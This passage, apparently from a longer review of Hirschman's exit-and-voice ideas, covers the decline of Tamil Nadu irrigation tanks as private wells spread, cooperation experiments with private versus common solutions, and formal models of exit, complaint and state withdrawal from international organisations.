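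In the three drier villages, the number of wells rose from 750 to 1,477, and the tanks' share of the irrigated area fell from 19 to 5 per cent. The tank at Kalladai had silted up so badly that the water was only navel-deep where a man once couldn't touch the bottom. Farmers had sunk wells to insure themselves against low water in the tank, and then had little reason to dig out the silt, which they considered the government's job anyway. One villager told the researchers that people there could agree on the annual festival of the mother goddess but not on cleaning the channel.

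Kalladai shows that a well can be both a response to a failing tank and a reason nobody repairs it. Balasubramanian and Selvaraj also describe wells in both ways, finding that a few wells helped limit a tank's decline but that further wells made it worse. Knowing that the tank failed first would therefore not establish how much harm the wells did later.

Soil helps with this problem because a tank's condition does not determine the soil around it. Lindberg and colleagues draw on a 2003 book in which David Mosse compared two groups of villages in the old Ramnad district. Tanks had fallen into disrepair in one group, while older forms of communal maintenance survived in the other. Lindberg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to soil that made it easier for farmers in the first group to manage individually. This fits the argument that people maintain a shared resource when they have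 no good substitute, although soil may also affect how easy a tank is to maintain.

### Other reasons for the decline

Free electricity and cheaper drilling help explain why farmers installed so many wells, so they are not really alternatives to the argument about wells. Jobs outside agriculture are a separate cause. In the villages that Lindberg and colleagues followed, non-farm work rose from 22 per cent of household income in 1980 to 34 per cent in 2005. Jegadeesan and Fujita consider such economic change the most fundamental cause of the recent decline. Young people in particular left farming, so fewer people were available for large repairs and the penalties for breaking the rules weakened.

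Some of those who left were poor. Water-turners, who operated the sluices, could earn more, and more reliably, in factories or on building sites than from a tank that might stay empty for a whole season. Some used their wages to buy or lease farmland. They were also leaving a system in which upper castes governed and Scheduled Castes did the work, and conflict between castes contributed to its decline. Leaving may have been an escape for these workers, even if landowners saw it as a loss of cooperation.

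The government also bears some responsibility. In *Tank Irrigation in India*, Palanisami (2022) describes decades of poor maintenance, along with building and farming on land that once supplied or stored the water. Silt and encroachment had cut storage capacity by about 30 per cent in most regions. In the early 1990s, the European Economic Community paid for tank improvements on condition that farmers formed official water users' associations. Jegadeesan and Fujita report, however, that officials in some villages set up these associations without considering the old informal ones, then neglected them after the project ended, and both kinds deteriorated.

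Many tanks were in poor condition long before anyone had a pump. Jegadeesan and Fujita cite Mosse's warning that early nineteenth-century British surveys classed up to 30 per cent of tanks as unusable. Before colonial rule, tanks relied on rulers' investment as well as villagers' labour. Researchers who assume that every tank was once in good condition will blame wells for some damage that is much older.

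The available data are better evidence of who suffers from a tank's decline than of what started it. A farmer without a well has less water to fall back on, whatever ruined the tank. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know the state of each tank before its users bought pumps. Later work has strengthened the evidence linking upkeep to performance. *Performance of community-based tank irrigation system and its determinants* (Sathiyamoorthy, Kajisa and Sakurai, 2023) combined surveys from two periods in 100 villages with satellite images, which don't depend on villagers' opinions of their tank. It found that tanks performed better where the community took part in managing them. This supports the claim that withdrawing labour harms a tank, but it does not show that wells caused people to withdraw their labour.

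### Shrinking tanks and attempts to restore them

The area irrigated by tanks in Tamil Nadu fell from about 890,000 hectares in 1971 to 360,000 in 2021–22, according to Rengalakshmi and colleagues. The total varies with rainfall, and they give 410,000 hectares for 2020–21. Wells have more than replaced the lost area. Suresh Kumar and Palanisami report that between 1970–71 and 2017–18, the tanks' share of the state's irrigated land fell from 35 to 14 per cent, while the wells' share rose from 30 to 64 per cent. Across India, the area irrigated by tanks roughly halved between 1953 and 2018, from 3.3 to 1.67 million hectares.

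Governments and foreign donors have spent large sums on restoring tanks since the 1980s, but India's National Bank for Agriculture and Rural Development (NABARD) describes a continuous decline over five decades. One weakness it identifies is that most programmes repaired single tanks, although many depend on overflow from tanks upstream. Tamil Nadu has also revived the name kudimaramathu for a government renovation programme. Suresh Kumar and Palanisami judged in 2020 that tanks were still performing poorly.

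Rengalakshmi and colleagues examined how a chain of 14 tanks near Mailam, in Villupuram district, changed between 2004 and 2024. Twelve of the tanks had disrupted links to others in the chain, and only four had a water users' association. Cropped area had fallen by 44 per cent, from 1,707 to 954 hectares. Farmers had dug more wells on land below the tanks and increasingly valued the tanks for refilling groundwater. This gives well owners a reason to care about tanks again, though they care more about seepage than about the sluices and field channels that other farmers need.

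Palanisami proposes closing the sluices of tanks that have averaged less than 40 per cent of capacity over five years, so that all their water soaks into the ground. This could make good use of the little water in these tanks, which would evaporate more slowly underground, but farmers without wells would lose their direct supply. Palanisami also recommends community wells where feasible, which would let these farmers share in the benefit.

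More private wells would also help some farmers. Suresh Kumar and Palanisami recommend helping farmers build them, and Palanisami estimates that land below tanks could support about 20 per cent more wells. The advice depends on keeping to such a limit, because the benefit of a new well to one farmer does not reliably indicate how much a village would benefit if every farmer dug one.

### Surveys of many irrigation systems

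Besides using private wells, farmers may exit by finding work in a city or outside agriculture. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson compare surveys that each covered dozens of irrigation systems, so they can look for patterns that a study of one village cannot reveal. Two of these surveys measured outside opportunities, and two others measured inequality among farmers instead.

| Survey | Systems | Measure of outside opportunities | Main result |
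|---|---|---|---|
| Bardhan, Tamil Nadu | 48 | Links to towns, such as buses and telephones; other sources of irrigation | Links to towns went with worse maintenance, more rule-breaking and more conflict |
| Fujita and colleagues, Philippines | 46 | Non-farm households relative to farm households | More non-farm households went with worse overall performance |
| Dayton-Johnson, Mexico | 54 | None; measured inequality in landholding | Inequality reduced maintenance overall |
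| Lam, Nepal | 127 | None; measured inequality in income | Inequality went with worse water delivery and lower productivity, but not with worse physical condition |

Half the systems in Pranab Bardhan's survey were tanks and half belonged to larger canal networks. Farmers with another source of irrigation seemed to break the water rules more often, which is the closest parallel to the studies of private wells, but the evidence was weak. The Philippine survey's index of good management combined maintenance rules, coordinated planting, taking turns with water and organised monitoring. When Fujita and colleagues examined these separately, they found that turn-taking and monitoring were less likely where there were more non-farm households.

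Neither measure shows which farmers could leave. A bus to the city may give a landless labourer a better alternative than it gives a large landowner. The surveys therefore support the claim that outside opportunities weaken cooperation, but not the narrower claim that it is the wealthy who withdraw. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson mention one case that fits the narrower claim. After villages in western Rajasthan divided some of their common pasture into private plots, large landowners could grow or buy most of their fodder and tended to lose interest in the remaining commons.

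Inequality is a poor proxy for exit options, since a rich farmer may have no alternative to the canal. Its effects also varied. Easter and Palanisami (1986) studied ten tank groups in Tamil Nadu and found that farmers were more likely to form an association where their farms were similar in size. Bardhan likewise found worse maintenance where landholdings were more unequal, but no significant effect on whether farmers followed the rules.

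In Mexico, inequality by itself seemed to improve canal maintenance. But unequal groups more often allocated water in proportion to land, and groups with that rule maintained their canals less well. On balance, inequality worsened maintenance. In Tamil Nadu, the village elite broke water rules more often than others, except where they had written the rules themselves. Farmers obeyed most often when they believed the whole group had made the rules. So a group may be able to keep some of its wealthier members' cooperation by involving them in decisions, but giving them sole control is not the best way to get everyone to comply.

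Reverse causation is a problem for these surveys too. Poor irrigation may push Philippine farmers into other work, which would produce the same correlation as other work drawing them away from the canals. This objection applies less to links to towns, because poor canal maintenance is unlikely to cause a village to gain a bus service. But better links may change wages, crops and local authority together, so their effect may not come from exit options alone.

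How much people depend on the water may matter as much as the jobs available elsewhere. Baker's 1997 study of 39 small irrigation systems in the north Indian state of Himachal Pradesh suggested that groups could withstand the pull of outside work if their members relied heavily on the water and differed little in caste, landholding or village. Groups with sharper differences came under more strain.

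Surveys of community-run systems may also miss the worst failures. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that groups that cannot organise themselves, or that break up over a serious conflict, will no longer exist when researchers arrive. If some canals disappeared because their wealthiest users had left, a survey of the surviving canals would understate the harm from exit.

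## 2002 to 2026: Laboratory tests of private solutions to shared problems

Tamil farmers did not get wells at random, so comparing well owners with their neighbours cannot isolate the effect of a well. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning exit options in games played for real money. They also set the prices, so they can measure how much extra people will pay for a private solution when a shared one would be cheaper.

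### Firewood and clean water in Colombia

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2002), in *Economic inequality and burden-sharing in the provision of local environmental quality*, ran such a game in three rural areas of Colombia with 120 villagers in groups of eight. In each round, a player divided eight months between gathering firewood and working for a wage. Gathering firewood paid well, but it eroded the soil and dirtied the water that all eight players shared. In ten groups, everyone could earn 30 a month in wages. In the other five, two randomly chosen players could earn 60 and the other six only 20, so the average was the same.

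Suppose a player spends x months in the forest, the whole group spends X, and the player's monthly wage is w. The gain to that player from slightly more time in the forest, per month, is

97.2 − 3.2x − X − w.

The first two terms give the value of the firewood, which falls as the player gathers more. X is the player's own loss from dirtier water, and w is the wage given up. A selfish player keeps gathering until the gain reaches zero or the eight months run out. When everyone earns 30, each player stops at six months, for a group total of 48 months. In the unequal groups, the two high-wage players would stay out of the forest and the six low-wage players would spend all eight months there, which also totals 48.

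Selfish players would therefore dirty the water equally in both kinds of group. They would also do badly, each earning 155 points in an equal group, compared with 645 if everyone spent only one month gathering.

The villagers did much better than this. They played at least eight rounds in silence, then at least nine more with five minutes of discussion between rounds. They could not threaten or pay one another during these discussions. The table gives averages for the last three rounds that Cardenas and colleagues analysed in each stage. The final column shows how much players gave up in each round by gathering less than the amount that would have earned them the most.

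| Players | Selfish prediction (months) | Without discussion | With discussion | Pesos given up per round, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wage | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 18 |
| Low wage | 8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 139 |
| Equal wage | 6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 66 |

High-wage players gathered less firewood than low-wage players, mainly because their time was worth more elsewhere. Low-wage players made most of the sacrifice, partly because they had more gathering to give up. By the end, a high-wage player's most profitable choice averaged only about 3.9 months of gathering. But low-wage players also held back more in proportion, gathering 62 per cent less than their most profitable choice, compared with 36 per cent less for high-wage players.

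The unequal groups had cleaner water than the equal ones, averaging 2.9 months in the forest instead of 3.6. In this game, a good outside income did not harm the shared resource. The high wage gave players a better use for their time, but they still had to drink the water, whereas the industrial fleets at Katsuura could take the mackerel and move on. The result comes from only five unequal groups, with ten high-wage players in total.

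### The price of independence

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, gave players an individual substitute for the shared solution. They recruited 160 participants at Leiden University in the Netherlands and put them in 40 groups of four. Some groups played the basic game, and the others a version with punishment.

Each of the four players received 10 units a round for ten rounds. A player could pay units into a common pool, pay them into a private pool or keep them. If the common pool reached 160 by the end, all players kept whatever they had not spent. A player whose private pool reached its own target kept their unspent units even if the common pool fell short. A player lost everything if neither pool reached its target.

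A fair share of the common target was 40 units. The private target varied from 80, twice the fair share, down to 40.

| Private target | Cost if all four go private | Extra cost compared with the common solution |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 320 | 160 |
| 70 | 280 | 120 |
| 60 | 240 | 80 |
| 50 | 200 | 40 |
| 40 | 160 | 0 |

When solving the problem alone cost 40 units, 99 per cent of players did so. When it cost 80 units, 15 per cent still solved it alone, but 80 per cent solved it together, with no authority to make them. On average, groups chose the common solution only if the private one cost at least 70 per cent more than a fair share of the common one, or about 68 units.

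Groups wasted most at the middle prices. Few people bought the private solution when it was very expensive, and at a price of 40 it cost no more than the common one. At prices in between, groups often split between the two. If the private solution costs 60 and two players buy it while the other two pay 40 each into the common pool, the group spends 200 units and the pool still falls short. The two contributors then lose the 60 units they each had left. Across all five prices, groups could have saved an average of 45 units by coordinating on the common solution.

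Players probably paid some of the premium for safety. A player who pays 40 towards the common solution keeps 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A private solution costing 68 leaves 32 for certain. Someone who cared only about average earnings would choose the private solution if the common one had less than a 53 per cent chance of success (32/60). People who dislike risk would choose it even when the common solution was more likely to succeed than that, as would people who prefer not to depend on others. Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate these motives, because in their game working alone was also the safer choice.

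### Punishing the people who go it alone

In earlier experiments without a private option, groups often sustained cooperation when members could punish one another. Gross and De Dreu allowed punishment in their second experiment. After each round, a player could assign up to five penalty points to each other player. Each point took one unit from the punisher and three from the target.

Punishment made groups more likely to reach the common solution, but it did not reduce free riding, and it left groups worse off overall. Players mostly punished those who were filling their private pools, who in turn punished the largest contributors to the common pool. Assigning another player the full five punishment points destroyed 20 units, half the fair share of the common solution.

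Players punished self-reliance more than free riding. The free riders in this game gave less than their share to the common pool, but more than the players who were saving for a private solution. The savers were therefore the bigger problem for someone trying to fill the pool.

Bystanders may judge differently. In *Developmental Patterns in Cooperative Contexts*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2026) explained a similar game to 141 Chinese children aged 5 to 10. Four players had to protect their tokens from mice. They could build one large fence for eight tokens, or any of them could build a small private fence for three. The children then heard about invented players and decided how many of each player's four gifts to take away. Free riders, who contributed nothing in this version, lost about 1.6 gifts on average, whether rich or poor. Players who built their own fence lost 0.6 if rich and 0.8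 if poor.

The children treated rich people more gently than poor people by about the same margin whether those people cooperated or went private, so they don't seem to have had a special tolerance for rich people who go private. They also had no tokens at stake, whereas the Leiden players lost money when a member of their group went private, which may explain much of the Leiden players' anger.

### Fear of exploitation and greed

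As the example of the private dam showed, greed for other people's contributions can explain free riding but not spending on private protection, whereas fear that others will not pay can explain both. Gross and De Dreu's results fit this distinction, because self-reliance in their groups was not simply another form of selfishness. After the game, each participant divided money between themselves and a stranger. More generous participants had given slightly more to the common pool (a correlation of 0.17) and kept slightly less for themselves (−0.18), but generosity was unrelated to what they had paid into their private pools (0.00). People who gave less than their share when the private solution was expensive were also no quicker to buy it once it became cheaper.

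If people choose private solutions because they fear that others will let them down, they should do so less among people who have proved reliable. *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas* (Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother, 2024) tested this with 371 American online workers in 70 groups. The participants first played 15 rounds of a trust game, in which one player could send money to another, who could return some of it or keep it all. The experiment randomly assigned each group payoffs that either rewarded trust or discouraged it. Players trusted their partners 72 per cent of the time when the payoffs rewarded trust and 40 per cent when they discouraged it.

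The same groups then played Gross and De Dreu's game, with the private solution requiring 50 per cent more than a fair share of the common one. Groups that had learned to trust were 34 percentage points more likely to reach the common solution and wasted 57 fewer units. Both kinds of group began in much the same way, but from the third round players in the low-trust groups put more into their private pools, which made the common target harder to reach.

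Free riding was equally common in both kinds of group, although Lo Iacono and colleagues had predicted that trust would also encourage greed, since a free rider gains more when others reliably pay. This suggests that fear explains more of the spending on private solutions than the 2019 experiment could establish by itself. The trust was specific to the group, and participants who had played the trusting version did not become significantly more trusting of people in general or more willing to support environmental policies.

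### When only some members can afford to leave

The players in these games all had the same resources. In their 2020 experiment, Gross and colleagues also tested unequal resources. They compared 25 groups whose members each had 90 units per round with 25 groups in which two members had 120 and two had 60. The common solution cost 180. In some rounds there was no private solution, and in others it cost 75, 65, 55 or 45. The poorer members could not afford the two highest prices.

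| Price of private solution | What a richer member keeps after buying it | What a poorer member keeps after buying it |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 45 | Cannot afford it |
| 65 | 55 | Cannot afford it |
| 55 | 65 | 5 |
| 45 | 75 | 15 |

A private solution that is worthless to anyone who cannot pay for it is a convex exit option in the sense of the fishery model.

The price of the private solution also limits how the group can share the cost of the common one. If everyone paid in proportion to their resources, the richer members would pay 60 each and keep 60, while the poorer ones would pay 30 and keep 30. A richer member does better this way than by going private at 75 or 65, but worse than by going private at 55. If everyone paid 45, the richer members would keep 75 and the poorer ones only 15. A cheaper private solution makes it harder for the poorer members to insist on a proportional split,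 just as a cheaper well did in the canal example.

When no private solution existed, groups reached the common target 78 per cent of the time, and inequality made no significant difference. Cooperation declined in both equal and unequal groups as private solutions became cheaper. When a private solution cost 45, none of the equal groups built the common solution, and 93 per cent of their members bought private ones. Among the unequal groups, 26 per cent still built the common solution, and only 55 per cent of members bought private ones.

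The two poorer members could contribute at most 120 of the 180 units, so the richer members must have contributed at least 60 between them whenever an unequal group succeeded. They did so even though they could easily have afforded private protection.

However, more people lost everything in the unequal groups. In the equal groups, 93 per cent of members were safe at the lowest price, so 7 per cent lost everything. In the unequal groups, the common solution protected 26 per cent and private solutions protected another 55 per cent at most, so at least 19 per cent lost everything.

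Across the prices, the poorer members ran the highest risk of this. They put more of their resources into the common solution than anyone else, but it could not succeed without help from richer members, who often gave nothing. The wealth gap grew as private solutions became cheaper. Equal groups learned to coordinate over successive rounds when the private solution cost 65 or 75, but unequal groups improved only when there was no private solution.

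Richer members sometimes used the private option to pressure the others. They tended to withdraw their support from the common solution when the poorer members contributed little. When the private solution cost 65 or 75, so that only the richer members could buy it, the poorer ones responded by contributing more. Gross and colleagues call the private option a "coercion device". Unlike the large farmer, who threatened to drill, these richer members applied pressure by actually leaving the common solution for a round.

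Generosity mattered more here than in the 2019 experiment, although generous people in that experiment also gave more to the common pool. Richer members who cared more about strangers' welfare contributed more to the common solution, and the poorer members of their groups earned more as a result. The richer members could see that the others had no private option, which gave a considerate person a stronger reason to stay than in a group of equals, where everyone could go private.

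Unequal groups can grow more unequal even when nobody can leave. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, put 240 people in groups of four, giving two members £20 each and the other two £10 each. Each group had to raise £30 or face a 50% chance that its members would lose whatever they had left, and there was no private solution. Poorer members consistently gave a larger share of their money, and inequality grew most in the groups that succeeded. For example, if the richer members gave £8 each and the poorer ones £7, the group would succeed, but the richer members would go from having twice as much as the poorer ones to having four times as much.

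A low price for leaving is therefore not the only cause of the wealth gap that Gross and colleagues observed. But it probably contributed, because each group faced every price and the gap widened as the price fell.

Before playing, participants in the experiment by Malthouse and colleagues also said what contributions they considered fair. If everyone had paid those amounts, the groups would have missed the target, so to reach it some members had to give more than they thought anyone should.

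### Voting to give up the private option

At the end of each set of ten rounds, Gross and colleagues had group members vote on whether to replace their choices in the last round with an outsider's. The 61 outsiders favoured common solutions more than the groups did, and their choices would have narrowed the wealth gap at the expense of the richer members.

In unequal groups, 51 per cent of poorer members and 37 per cent of richer members voted for the outsider. People who had earned more were less willing to delegate. A vote needed three of the four members to pass, so at least one richer member had to agree, and only 30 per cent of votes succeeded.

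More surprisingly, almost half of the poorer members voted against an outsider who would probably have helped them. They may not have expected the help. Participants did not learn what the outsider had decided until the end of the experiment, so the poorer members could not find out earlier that outsiders tended to favour them.

*Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality* (Gross and Böhm, 2020) reports two studies in which group members could vote to abolish private solutions. According to *Cooperation or Self-Reliance* (Kuzeljevic, 2025), each group had five members, three with 80 units and two with 130. Groups voted overwhelmingly for abolition, which increased cooperation and reduced inequality, especially between members who differed in their ability to manage alone. Support for abolition fell as private solutions became more affordable.

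A richer member can have reason to vote away her own exit. In her own study, Kuzeljevic used the same amounts of wealth, with a private solution costing 70 and a common one costing 200, or 40 per person. A member with 130 keeps 60 if she goes private, but 90 if everyone contributes an equal share and the common solution succeeds. She may still go private if she expects the others to contribute too little or the other rich member to leave. Closing the exit for everyone removes the worry that the other rich member will leave. It also gives the others a credible promise that she will stay, which the poorer fisher in the two-season model lacked.

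This may be why abolishing the private solution was more popular than handing decisions to an outsider. Members who give up the private solution still decide how much to contribute, whereas an outsider can make the richer members pay more.

Abolishing private solutions is riskier when they are cheap. In the 2020 experiment by Gross and colleagues, groups without a private option failed 22 per cent of the time, and when a group failed, its members lost whatever they had kept. When the private solution cost 45, the same as an equal share of the common one, only 7 per cent of the members of equal groups lost everything. Abolishing it would have increased the risk to those groups without reducing their costs. The falling support for abolition that Gross and Böhm found may therefore reflect sound judgement as well as a preference for independence.

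A group may also vote for a restriction that some of its members oppose. Under simple majority rule, three poorer members could outvote two richer ones and remove an exit the richer two wanted to keep.

Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest a different policy for communities where trust is low, in which governments might do better to subsidise private solutions, such as electric cars, than to fund a common one, such as public transport, that people may not use. Private solutions cost more in total, but a common one that fails wastes everything people put into it. This advice assumes that most people can afford the private solution once it is subsidised. If they cannot, the subsidy would mainly help richer members to leave.

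Kuzeljevic studied how people behave when they expect their wealth to change. In an online survey, 125 people imagined being a poor or rich member of a five-person group and divided their units over two rounds. In some versions, a poor member had a 50 per cent chance of becoming rich before the second round, and a rich member had a 75 per cent chance of becoming poor.

The chance of becoming rich led people to put more into the private solution and less into the common one. This makes sense given the prices, because a member who stays poor has 80 units and would keep only 10 after buying private protection for 70, while one who becomes rich halfway through has 105 and would keep 35. The risk of becoming poor had no significant effect, although Kuzeljevic had predicted that it would make rich members contribute more to the common solution. Participants were not told what others in their group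 had chosen and only imagined the change in their wealth, so the result is weaker evidence than behaviour in a live group. It suggests that people may withdraw support from a shared solution before they can afford to leave it.

### Small stakes and safe substitutes

Participants in the 2020 experiment earned an average of €11.60 for about an hour, including a guaranteed €6.50. Since 100 units were worth €0.50 and nobody had more than 120 in a round, a wrong guess about the other players could cost at most €0.60, whereas a farmer who misjudges his neighbours may lose a harvest. Larger stakes could make people either more or less likely to choose a private solution, because they increase the value of both its safety and the savings from a common one.

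The participants in Leiden also sat in separate cubicles and had no reputation to protect. In Colombia, the players had known one another for most of their lives and earned about a day and a half's wages. They cooperated well, but they had no private source of clean water, so the experiment cannot show whether neighbours would have kept using the common source if they had one. The trust experiment suggests that a good shared history would make them more likely to do so, because even a short series of successful exchanges between strangers made them less likely to choose a private solution.

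The private option also never failed in these games. If private protection in Gross and De Dreu's game had cost 60 units and failed as often as open wells in Coimbatore district (47 per cent), players who chose it would have kept about 21 units on average. The common solution, which cost 40, would have needed only a 35 per cent chance of success to match this. An experiment with an unreliable private option could test how much of the apparent preference for independence is a preference for certainty.

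In *Scientific American*'s *How We Roll*, Michael Varnum, a psychologist not involved in the 2019 study, guessed that people in countries with more inequality and less generous public benefits, such as the United States, might be even more inclined than the study's Dutch participants to solve shared problems on their own. Lo Iacono and colleagues used American participants but tested only one price, so their results cannot show whether Americans would pay a higher premium.

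Inequality in the laboratory is also artificial, since the experimenters in Leiden decided who was rich. People who have earned their money might feel less obliged to share it. Malthouse and colleagues tested this by giving the larger sums to the winners of an arithmetic task in some groups and to the winners of a lottery in others. People contributed about as much whether they had earned their wealth or won it by chance.

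The games probably exaggerate the harm that leaving does to tax-funded services. Warren wrote for the British Psychological Society in 2020 that people who use private health care or schools still have to pay for the public ones. In the experiments, a member who chose a private solution did not have to contribute to the common one, which cost the same however many people needed it. The games therefore resemble the canal or the village tank more than a public school.

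## 2006 to 2026: The threat to leave and the withdrawal of powerful states

In the Leiden experiments, richer players sometimes got poorer ones to contribute more by showing that they could manage alone. Hirschman had worried mainly that exit would deprive an organisation of its critics, but he also saw that managers listen to people who might leave. From 2006, political scientists developed this second idea into formal games, in which an exit option strengthens its holder's bargaining position even if nobody leaves. International organisations are a good place to study this effect, because a powerful state that withdraws can take a large share of the budget with it.

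### When a complaint gets an answer

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) describes a game between a government and a citizen. Before the game starts, the government has taken something worth 1 from her, perhaps by raising a tax or cutting a service. She can leave, complain or put up with the loss. Leaving gives her E, the value of her exit option, and putting up with it gives her 0. Complaining lowers her payoff by c. If the government then returns what it took, she ends up with 1 − c. If it ignores her, she can still leave and get E − c, or stay and get −c.

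The government keeps the 1 unless it gives way to her complaint. If she stays, it also gains L, the value of whatever she provides, such as votes or investment. It therefore gets 1 + L if she accepts the loss, L if it gives way and 1 if she leaves.

A citizen's complaint works only if she could credibly leave and the government needs her to stay. If she has no worthwhile exit, she will stay even when ignored, so the government ignores her. If she would leave, the government gives way only if her staying is worth more to it (L) than what it would keep by refusing her (1).

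Suppose that complaining costs a member 0.2 and that keeping her is worth 1.5 to the government. A member whose exit option is worth 0.3 will complain, because complaining gets her 0.8. A member whose exit option is worth 0.9 would also win if she complained, but she would end up with only 0.8, so she leaves without complaining.

| Member's exit option | If keeping her is worth 1.5 | If keeping her is worth 0.6 |
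|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays in silence and gets 0 | Stays in silence and gets 0 |
| 0.3 | Complains and gets 0.8 | Leaves and gets 0.3 |
| 0.9 | Leaves and gets 0.9 | Leaves and gets 0.9 |

When keeping a member is worth only 0.6, the government ignores every complaint. The member with 0.3 then leaves at once, since complaining first would reduce her payoff to 0.1.

This largely reconciles Hirschman's fear with the claim that exit strengthens voice. Raising a member's exit option from 0 to 0.3 gives her a voice, but raising it to 0.9 removes her reason to use it. Clark and colleagues call it tragic when wealthy parents who could force public schools to reform send their children to private ones instead. The government also loses, because it gets 1 when it could have had 1.5. If complaining reduced her payoff by only 0.05, the member with 0.9 would complain, get 0.95 and stay.

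Her complaint may not help anyone else, as Wilson argued about demanding parents. A government may be able to satisfy the people it needs and nobody else, much as the small farmers cut the large farmer's levy. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments accommodated industries whose skilled workers and investors could go elsewhere, while preying on the rest of the population.

### Silence and bluff

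In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. If it needs its members, it takes nothing from those who could credibly threaten to leave. Taking the benefit from the member with 0.9 would drive her out and leave the government with 1, compared with 1.5 if it does nothing. She therefore keeps her benefit without complaining. The people with the most influence may complain least, so the amount of lobbying or protest is a poor measure of power.

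Citizens' silence can also hide a government's weakness. Clark and colleagues argue that East Germany's rulers could ignore the public only while people could not leave, and that the events of 1989 showed how much the regime depended on its citizens.

Members who cannot leave can still gain by complaining if the government cannot tell them from those who can. Suppose that everyone complains, and that keeping a member is again worth 1.5. Giving way brings the government 1.5, while ignoring a complaint brings it 1 if the member leaves and 2.5 if she was bluffing. The government therefore does better to give way if more than two thirds of those complaining would leave. The small farmers in the canal example faced the same problem when they had not seen the driller's price.

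Uncertainty about the government is less helpful. The member with 0.3 gets 0.8 if her complaint succeeds and 0.1 if she complains in vain and then leaves, so she will complain only if she thinks the chance of success is at least 29 per cent. A government that would have given way may therefore lose members who did not expect it to.

### Bargaining as a group

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) separates how much a group's voice can achieve from whether the group chooses to develop one. In the model, members and their leaders divide something worth 1. If members spend resources to organise, they bargain with the leaders, and the two sides split equally the gain from avoiding a break. If members don't organise, the leaders offer them just enough to stop them leaving.

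Suppose that a mass departure would leave the leaders with 0.2 and that organising reduces the members' payoff by 0.15. If leaving is worth 0.3 to the members, there is 0.5 to split equally, so bargaining gets them 0.55, or 0.40 net of organising. That is better than the 0.30 they would get otherwise. If leaving is worth 0.6, bargaining gets them 0.70, or 0.55 net of organising, so they do better to accept the 0.60 the leaders will offer anyway. In this example, a better exit option makes the members less vocal even though they are treated better.

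Loyalty can leave members worse off in this model. If attachment to the organisation lowers the value of leaving from 0.6 to 0.3, members organise, as Hirschman expected, but end up with 0.40 instead of 0.60. Another kind of loyalty makes members more willing to work together for change. If it cut the cost of organising to 0.05 while leaving was still worth 0.6, they would organise and end up with 0.65.

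Leaders in the model usually want to make organising harder. They have mixed incentives to stop members from leaving, since members who cannot leave will accept less but are more likely to organise. No one leaves in the model, because the members are all alike and the leaders know exactly what would keep them. Gehlbach also assumes that members can organise whenever doing so would benefit them as a group, which sets aside Olson's free-rider problem.

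### People who cannot leave

If the power to leave gives people influence, one remedy for unequal influence is to give that power to those who lack it. In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) argues that exit can be an effective and easy-to-use form of power for people with little voice. Ordinary citizens may lack the time, education or contacts to influence a bureaucracy, but they can switch to another provider if someone gives them the means. Full employment or a guaranteed income makes it easier to leave a bad employer. Warren thinks democracies should distribute exit options as deliberately as they distribute votes.

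*Exit, Voice, and Democracy* (2011), a blog post about the article, welcomes the argument but objects that Warren relies on the state to provide these exits and treats most departures from the state itself as free riding. Capital flight that deprives public services of funding may be free riding, but people who leave to escape a government's domination may take nothing from those who stay.

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Leonard Schoppa objects on more practical grounds that Clark and colleagues' own game requires the organisation to need the person who might leave, and a hospital hardly needs any single patient, particularly if another will take the bed. Many places also have only two or three hospitals or schools within reach. A voucher could then give people enough choice that they stop organising, but not enough to make hospitals or schools compete for them.

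Schoppa also disputes the idea that people who cannot leave have no influence. A sharp rise in the price of water may bring crowds into the streets because nobody can do without it. Even a small protest shows a government that it has gone too far, and it may back down long before the protesters could overthrow it. Clark and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the government already knows how its policies affect people. Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond most when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and least in between.

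This criticism applies less to Gehlbach's model than Schoppa suggests. With the figures above, members whose exit option is worth nothing can still get 0.40 by organising, or 0.25 after costs, because the leaders would suffer if talks broke down. But the members must be willing to leave together even though they would gain nothing by leaving.

Schoppa's curve comes from reasoning rather than measurement, and the evidence from earlier sections gives it little support. In James and John's experiment, the number of alternative practices made no clear difference to patients' willingness to complain. In Tamil Nadu, farmers without wells had no alternative to the tanks, yet villages with many private wells took less part in managing them. People who cannot leave have a reason to organise, but they may lack the money or numbers to succeed once better-off members have gone.

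### When states withdraw

States also leave international organisations, and researchers can count these withdrawals because states must announce them. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen recently, despite the attention paid to Brexit and to American withdrawals. By some calculations, states carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

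States are most likely to withdraw when they want different policies from the other members and are losing power relative to them. A declining state has reason to force a confrontation now because its bargaining position will be weaker later, while a rising state can wait. Populist and nationalist governments have not been consistently more likely to leave than others. Researchers disagree about whether organisations with more authority over their members lose more members.

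None of this shows that powerful states leave more often than weak ones. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, counted 100 withdrawals by powerful states, which they defined as states that were among the richest fifth of an organisation's members or had one of its three largest economies. At least a fifth of any organisation's members are powerful by that definition, so 100 withdrawals could be roughly what one would expect by chance. A proper comparison would divide each group's withdrawals by the number of memberships it held.

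Powerful states also choose which organisations to leave. In January 2026, the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. These were mostly smaller bodies, forums and programmes, and included only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which it belongs. It stayed in the United Nations, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. This fits Hirschman's observation that members with an effective voice have less need to leave.

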